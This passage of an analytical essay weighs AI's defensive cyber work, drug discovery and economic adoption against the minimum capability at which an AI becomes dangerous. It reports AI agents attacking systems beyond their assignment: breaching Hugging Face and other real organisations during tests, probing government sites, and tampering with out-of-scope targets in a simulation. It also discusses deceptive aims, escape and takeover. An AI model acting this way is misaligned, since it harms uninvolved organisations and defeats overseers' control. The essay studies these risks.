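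People still had to check the results. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's researchers review every patch before it goes to the maintainers. By the time the scan and this manual analysis ended, ten days after the start, the maintainers had released patches for 61 of the flaws and prepared patches for 43 more. People were discussing another 299 in public. (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) takes these figures to describe other bugs in the kernel, in which case fewer of the 948 had patches.)

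Hackaday also describes a flaw that shows how slow the later stages can be. A researcher at Anthropic reported it, and the company's model, Claude, wrote a working attack to demonstrate it. Unlike the flaws in OpenAI's run, this one could be exploited without an account on the target machine. The kernel's maintainers released a repair that changed four lines of code in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. One researcher's scan found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and he saw strangers apparently searching for them. Hackaday knew of no mass attack by early November.

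### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company would not release the model to the public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, and in October it merged the project into a programme that offers vetted defenders three levels of access.

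Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders, pays security engineers to work with open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and inspect. The engineers check every finding before a maintainer sees it. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers used AI to set up an automated testing laboratory in less than a day, a job that would normally take at least several weeks.

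| Work | Who makes the repairs | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, to 2 November | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | 5,087 reported | 629 |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scan, April to October | Mostly the owners of the software | About 134,500 found | Over 9,300 patches |
| OpenAI's Linux run, after ten days | Kernel maintainers | 948 | 61 |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Maintainers with paid engineers | 51 issues | 19 |

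The rows don't give comparable rates of repair, because the Glasswing row includes many minor flaws and one patch can repair several flaws. The Glasswing figure for patches comes from Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which also reports that only 33 organisations supplied data. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* gives the figures for the first week of Patch the Planet.

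Anthropic's open-source figures are the most useful because the company has published them more than once. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with patches doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers patched a little over three flaws a day during those five months. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

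The true share of flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them, and some of its reports are mistaken. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent most of its reports directly to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) looked at 34 reports published by curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl maintainers had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet judged the other nine.

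VulnCheck, a security company, also points out that Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than two months earlier. VulnCheck compares that number with the nearly 38,000 candidate flaws Anthropic has found, which is unfair to the maintainers because nobody has told them about most of those. But outsiders can't easily check the higher figure of 629. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

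In May Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Many projects have very few people to do this work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

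Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI says people marked over 70,000 findings from its security tool as fixed between March and June, and that an automatic check counted more than 500,000 as fixed. The automatic count is weaker evidence than the manual one, and neither company says how many of these flaws an attacker could have used.

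### How well AI can attack

A model that can confirm a flaw by building a working attack is already a capable attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a series of steps, 32 in one range. According to Anthropic's May update, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

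As in the earlier 50-step example, a model that can retry failed steps doesn't have to be very reliable at each one. Retries are riskier on a real network, where each failure may alert someone.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute calculated that the length of METR's software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the tasks would become about seven times as long in a year. On the institute's own cyber tasks, the newest models were doing better than the earlier trend.

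In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By then, on the same trend, the leading models would complete tasks roughly three to seven times as long as before. Defenders with early access therefore have limited time to repair the flaws Mythos Preview can find, and will soon have to look for flaws it missed.

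OpenAI reached a similar judgement about its own model, GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September it gave Astra that rating. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

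A model can reach the Critical level and still be below D. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and humanity could recover from that. However, the ability to attack well-defended systems without help would also be useful to an AI trying to escape human control.

The UK institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber restrictions switched off. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, was 6.3%.

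### The breaches of 2026

By then, agents had done this outside a simulation. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April. In September, it disclosed a fourth case, and OpenAI said that its agents had probed US government websites. Both companies investigated, published reports, tightened their controls and paused some of their work.

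These were real intrusions into organisations that had not agreed to take part, but the victims recovered and the developers could make corrections. This doesn't establish that the agents were below D, because one would expect the same outcome from a dangerous ability used for a limited purpose. If METR is right about the motive, the agents had no reason to destroy anything or to keep control of what they had entered. An agent with the same ability and a more ambitious aim might have done much more.

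The correction was also slow compared with the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's later run on the Linux kernel found and tested almost a thousand ways to take control of a machine in about the same length of time, so an AI trying to spread could do a lot in nine days.

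Having many agents gave no protection either. If 1,200 people from different organisations had faced the same opportunity, some would probably have refused and warned somebody. More than half of these agents joined in. They had been running in the same test for the same developer, so they are better thought of as a single actor.

### Why repairs come later than attacks

An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they know how it works. Defenders have to wait for the repair, and then for everyone affected to install it. Suppose both sides find a flaw on the same day. The patch takes r days, and afterwards half of the systems still exposed install it every h days. The share exposed on day t, once the patch is out, is

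E(t) = 2^(−(t − r)/h)

The first row below uses Anthropic's average of 14 days for r and an invented figure of 10 days for h.

| Situation | Average time a system is exposed | Time until 1% are still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in 14 days, exposure halves every 10 days | 28 days | 80 days |
| AI cuts the patch to 1 day | 15 days | 67 days |
| People install twice as fast | 21 days | 47 days |

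Faster patching nearly halves the average exposure but does much less for the systems that update last. When only 1% of 2.1 million servers remain unpatched, 21,000 are still vulnerable. By then, an attacker may be unable to break into a particular server but can still find others to attack.

The period after the patch appears is also more dangerous in one respect, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. Until then, only people or AIs able to find the flaw themselves can use it. OpenAI expects that less capable models may be able to build attacks from flaws that others have disclosed, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. An attacker therefore needs less ability from the day the patch comes out, and this remains true for attacks on anyone who has not installed it.

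Defenders have a second disadvantage, which is that an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw. If a program has 100 flaws and defenders have a 95% chance of repairing each one, their chance of repairing them all is 0.6%. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

But a single flaw is often not enough to break into a machine. The 948 Linux flaws are useful only to someone who already has some access, so an attacker first needs another flaw or a stolen password. Precautions such as a second login check and good activity records can stop or expose an attack whichever flaw it uses, even before a patch exists, and they don't require advanced AI.

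Defenders can also look for flaws before they release software. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the developers repaired three of them within days of introducing them. When developers catch a flaw before release, users don't have to install a repair. If catching flaws this early became routine, new software could be much safer than old software and the advantage might move to defenders, although the old software would remain in use for years.

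### U, D and the size of a failure

U is low for much of this work. Public models weaker than Mythos Preview already find large numbers of flaws, and repairing those helps people even if others remain. Defending against the strongest attackers is more demanding, because defenders have to find the same flaws that the attackers' AI can find. U therefore rises with the ability of that AI, as it does for the tools for inspecting chips.

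D is harder to place because breaking into computers would not by itself kill everyone, but one of Yudkowsky's examples of an AI past the first critical try is a system that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. A model that can find hundreds of ways to take over Linux machines has an important part of that ability. It would also have to get into the machines in the first place, keep control of them unnoticed, and know how to build its successor. Nobody has shown that a current model can do all this, but the gap between doing the best defensive work and being dangerous may be small.

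So Yudkowsky's conclusion could be right here even without nanotechnology or a decisive act. Having many maintainers and reversible patches doesn't separate U from D, since both depend largely on skill at finding flaws and proving they can be exploited. Restricting access to the strongest models helps against human attackers, but not against a model with the wrong aims that the defenders themselves are running.

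The many actors do change how much damage one failure causes. Most bad patches affect one project, and its maintainers can withdraw them. Other failures are larger or, like a theft of data, impossible to reverse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

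Failures stay small only if projects fail independently. Suppose a thousand projects each have a 1% chance per year of accepting a patch that lets an attacker in (again an invented figure). If the projects write and check their patches independently, about ten will accept such a patch each year, and the rest can warn their users and help with repairs. If all thousand rely on one AI to write and check their patches, and there is a 1% chance that this AI has the wrong aims, the expected number of bad patches is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that every project fails at once.

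## Medicine and the wider economy: gains that wait for trials and adoption

Programmers can sometimes repair a software flaw in days, but a company usually needs years to show that a new drug is safe and effective. Like the vaccine discussed earlier, a successful drug can combine high leverage with low speed. Even a cure for cancer would not be a pivotal act, because AI developers would carry on as before. But an AI too weak to carry out a pivotal act might still help find a cure.

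### From a design to an approved drug

Drug research often starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test the best candidate on cells and animals. If the results are good enough, doctors give it to people in three phases of trials. The figures below for those phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

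| Stage | People tested | Typical time | Share that move on | What better thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | None | Often several years | Varies | Most of it |
| Laboratory and animal tests | None | Months or longer | Varies | Some, if predictions can replace tests |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | A little |
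| Phase 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Some, if the drug works better |
| Phase 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | Some, if the drug works better |
| Regulator's review | None | Roughly 6 to 12 months | Varies | A little |

On these averages, a drug that enters Phase 1 has a 6% or 7% chance of getting through all three phases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe.

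Better thinking shortens trials only indirectly, by helping to find better drugs. Chance differences between patients can hide a small benefit, so companies need large trials to detect one. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Choosing better targets would also save years of work on drugs that turn out not to help. But a trial that measures the effect of a year's treatment lasts at least a year, however good the drug is.

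### AI-designed drugs in 2026

One of the most advanced AI-designed drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to pick the protein TNIK as the target and another to design the molecule. The company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for preclinical testing.

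The drug then had to go through trials like any other. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients taking 60 mg a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

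In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had started treatment in Phase 3. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if all goes well. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial should run until the end of 2029. Each patient is treated for only one of those roughly three years, and much of the rest presumably goes on finding suitable patients. More money and better organisation might shorten recruitment more than a cleverer AI would. Even if the AI had designed the drug instantly, patients would get it at most 18 months earlier.

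As of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts because the company that discovered it used physics-based simulation along with machine learning.

There is also no good evidence yet that AI-designed drugs are more likely to work than other drugs. City News Service describes an analysis from 2024 in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the industry average. Only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same as for other drugs, and the sample was small. AI may therefore have become good at designing molecules that people tolerate, but not much better at choosing what will cure them. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

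The minimum useful capability (U) for designing a drug is nevertheless low. A chemistry program can propose a useful molecule without being able to write software or understand people's motives. Its users don't have to trust it, because trials test every drug the same way, whoever designed it. Someone could misuse such a program to design a poison, but that is very far from the minimum dangerous capability (D). These abilities are enough for valuable work but not for catastrophe, though the work does nothing to stop a destructive AI.

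### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

A much more capable AI might do far more for medicine than design molecules. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers how much more. He suggests that extra intelligence helps little when something else is the limit, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. Experiments on cells and animals take time, and sometimes the necessary data don't exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people will do or allow, and physical laws limit what is possible.

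Amodei still expects very large gains. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His main example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a larger number of talented researchers would have made the discovery sooner. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

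The history of CRISPR is weaker evidence than it appears, because we know in hindsight which neglected idea deserved attention. Researchers at the time had to choose among many ideas, most of which would have failed. An AI might choose better, or it might still have to test many of them. Amodei himself says his predictions are guesses.

He expects trials to become less of an obstacle as drugs improve, because he thinks much of their slowness comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would arguably have been enough. Over longer periods, he expects AI to find ways around other limits, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals.

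The AI Amodei has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that this same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him. So by his own account, the AI that would compress a century of medicine into a decade may well be above D. Its benefits would arrive over years, but its developers would need to get its aims right first. Only a more modest medical programme could rely on a passively safe AI.

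In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI will "jam or overload" the regulatory system with new drugs. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting an AI's predictions in place of some tests. For example, a toxicity prediction might remove the need to test a drug on several animal species.

His views on the pace of AI have changed more than his views on medicine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. But he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the July attack on Hugging Face. He thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation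 that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. He continued to oppose a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. (His company would also lose a great deal of money from one.)

If trials are the main limit on medicine, slowing AI would harm patients less than one might expect. Hospitals can test only so many drugs at once, so delaying the design of more does little harm while promising candidates are already waiting. The harm would be greater if the delay held back the better drug targets and laboratory methods that Amodei hopes for.

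### Why Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson

Yudkowsky made a similar point about vaccines in September 2021, when he and Paul Christiano were discussing how gradually AI would change the world. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time". He expected this delay to continue until an AI was capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy.

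Amodei concludes from such delays that even a very powerful AI will need years to transform medicine. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI will have little economic effect until it no longer needs anyone's permission. He thinks rich countries have built economies that block small improvements, so an AI slightly cleverer than people would achieve little in a heavily regulated industry. An AI would have to be able to manipulate officials or overthrow governments to transform such an economy quickly, and by then it could also kill everyone. He told Christiano that he mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. In one of his examples, the company that destroys the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would have approved the car a few years too late.

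If he is right, slow adoption offers no protection and also removes a warning. People judge AI partly by how much it has changed their lives, and regulations could keep that change small while systems in laboratories become dangerous.

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in many industries. When Yudkowsky asked where this could happen, Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse to let people build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

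Medicine now offers a little evidence for Christiano's view. According to City News Service, Insilico earned $106 million in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, mostly from other companies that wanted its drugs or its help. None of those drugs had completed Phase 3. So AI can earn money in a heavily regulated industry well before regulators approve its products, although the sum is tiny compared with the changes Christiano had in mind.

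Yudkowsky's phrase "bureaucratic time" covers both waiting for permission and waiting to find out whether the vaccine works. Finding out requires enough unvaccinated volunteers to catch the disease. Suppose 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo, 0.5% of them fall ill each month, and the researchers need 150 cases among them to be confident of the result. They have to wait two months, even if no official delays them. An AI that bypassed the regulator could release the vaccine sooner but would not know whether it worked, unless it had the kind of patient model that Levitt says nobody has.

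An AI trying to harm people could ignore much of this. It would not ask for approval and would have no reason to run safety trials. It would still need some evidence that a weapon worked, so missing data would limit it too, but probably less than it limits a drug company. This supports Yudkowsky, because the rules and trials that delay the benefits of AI don't delay the harm by the same amount. Slow progress in medicine is therefore poor evidence that D is high.

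### Normal technology and bottlenecks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change the whole economy slowly. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Researchers can move quickly at the first stage, but the other two stages take decades.

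Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant training workers and organising them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes, and they expect adoption to be especially slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

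Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption makes AI safer, because a company will not give an AI important work until it has done well at less important work. A system that keeps misinterpreting its instructions should therefore never reach a position where it could do great damage. But an AI with the wrong aims might behave well until it reached such a position. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can address, whereas Yudkowsky thinks developers are likely to fail. Slow adoption also doesn't stop an AI from harming organisations that haven't adopted it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

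The economic part of their argument depends on bottlenecks, which are the steps that hold up the rest of a task. If AI removes a share s of the time a task takes and leaves the remaining steps unchanged, the whole task can become at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. An AI that did 80% of the work instantly would therefore make the task only five times as fast.

| Share of the time that AI removes | Greatest possible speed-up |
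|---|---|
| 17% (18 months of design before 7.5 years of trials and review) | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The tenfold speedup in biology that Amodei describes would require AI to remove at least 90% of the time progress now takes. Designing drugs faster would not be nearly enough. AI would also have to shorten most of the experiments and trials.

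The formula limits how quickly one drug can reach patients, but not how many drugs can go through trials at the same time. If hospitals tested ten times as many drugs, each might still take eight years, but ten times as many could arrive every year. Amodei relies heavily on this kind of parallel work. It requires enough patients, doctors and regulators, so he worries about overloading the system.

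The ceiling also rises very steeply as AI's share of the work nears 100%. Going from 50% to 80% raises it from 2 to 5, but going from 99% to 99.9% raises it from 100 to 1,000. If people remained the slowest step until AI replaced them, the economy could speed up suddenly after years of modest gains. Christiano has argued that this is unlikely, because by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be adding only modestly to its output. Even so, bottlenecks that last for years may eventually end, and we can't infer from slow growth today how fast the economy would grow without them.

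### Adoption and output in 2026

The figures for 2026 are consistent with many companies having started to use AI without yet gaining much from it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same US Census Bureau question. The share would take almost ten more years to reach 80% if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points, or a little over four if it kept growing by the same proportion. Eight months of data can't show which is more likely.

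Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may have benefited more. Companies may also be paying now for changes that will bring profits later, as factory owners did with electricity.

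Software shows the bottleneck most clearly, because AI agents are very good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. (This is a rough calculation, since more coding activity does not always mean that people finish the same work faster.)

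These numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption. They also fit Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would have only modest economic effects before it became dangerous. The two views differ over what a laboratory might build while companies are still learning to use last year's models, and adoption surveys don't measure that.

### Losing control in reversible steps

Slow adoption may bring its own danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Each company and government would hand work to AI for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with competitors.

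Kulveit and colleagues observe that societies serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, leave or refuse an order. If AIs do most of the work and pay for most of the state, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxes.

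The losses could reinforce one another. Companies that had replaced their workers with AI might spend some of the profits lobbying for laws that helped them replace more. AI-produced news and entertainment might make this seem normal. People who had lost economic influence would then find it harder to use political influence to win it back.

Small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose, for illustration, that people hand over 1% of their remaining decisions to AI each month. After five years they would still make about 55% (0.99⁶⁰) of the decisions they make now, and after 20 years about 9%. No single month's change would look decisive, and people could easily reverse any one of them.

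Whether people could reverse all of it depends on how they take decisions back. If they recovered 0.5% of the AIs' decisions every month while still handing over 1% of their own, their share would settle at a third. But their ability to recover decisions might shrink with their influence. Suppose they recover 2% of the AIs' decisions each month when they make nearly all decisions themselves, and this rate falls in proportion to their share. Their share then settles at a half. If the rate starts at 0.9%, their share falls slowly towards zero. A modest difference in how well people defend their influence could therefore determine whether they keep a large part of it or almost none.

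In this scenario, decisiveness and reversibility describe a single step well but the whole process badly. D has a similar weakness, because it measures one AI's ability to cause unrecoverable harm. A thousand AIs could each be below D and do exactly what their owners wanted, yet together leave people unable to change course.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

The owner of a company can leave almost every decision to its managers and still keep control, because the owner can dismiss them. Shareholders and voters could keep this kind of control even if AIs made 99% of everyday decisions, so the 55% in the example matters little unless people also lose the power to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues expect that power to weaken, because owners and voters rely on courts, police and officials to enforce their rights, and AIs could come to run those institutions too.

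AI could also help people notice the problem and resist it. A citizen with a loyal and capable AI adviser might understand a proposed law better than most politicians do now, and could find others who shared their concern. This requires the advisers to be well aligned, and it doesn't remove competitive pressure. A company whose adviser warned against replacing its staff might still replace them if its rivals were about to do the same.

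Governments could slow the process or replace the influence that people lose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers who keep their workers and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, long-term income support. He also wants courts and lawmakers to oversee autonomous weapons, because human soldiers might refuse an illegal order and an automated army might not. These measures would help, but income support would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their work, so people would have to secure their rights while they still had influence.

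Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI. If adoption takes decades, voters and regulators will have many chances to see what is going wrong. But slow changes can be hard to oppose, because each one harms few people and benefits someone who will defend it.

It is also doubtful that this could happen while every AI is below D. To make people unnecessary, AIs would have to run companies, govern countries and fight wars about as well as people do. A single system able to do all of that would probably be dangerous if it had the wrong aims. AIs below D could therefore cause this harm only if many narrower systems shared the work. Otherwise, the AIs that people handed control to over the years would already have been capable of seizing it.
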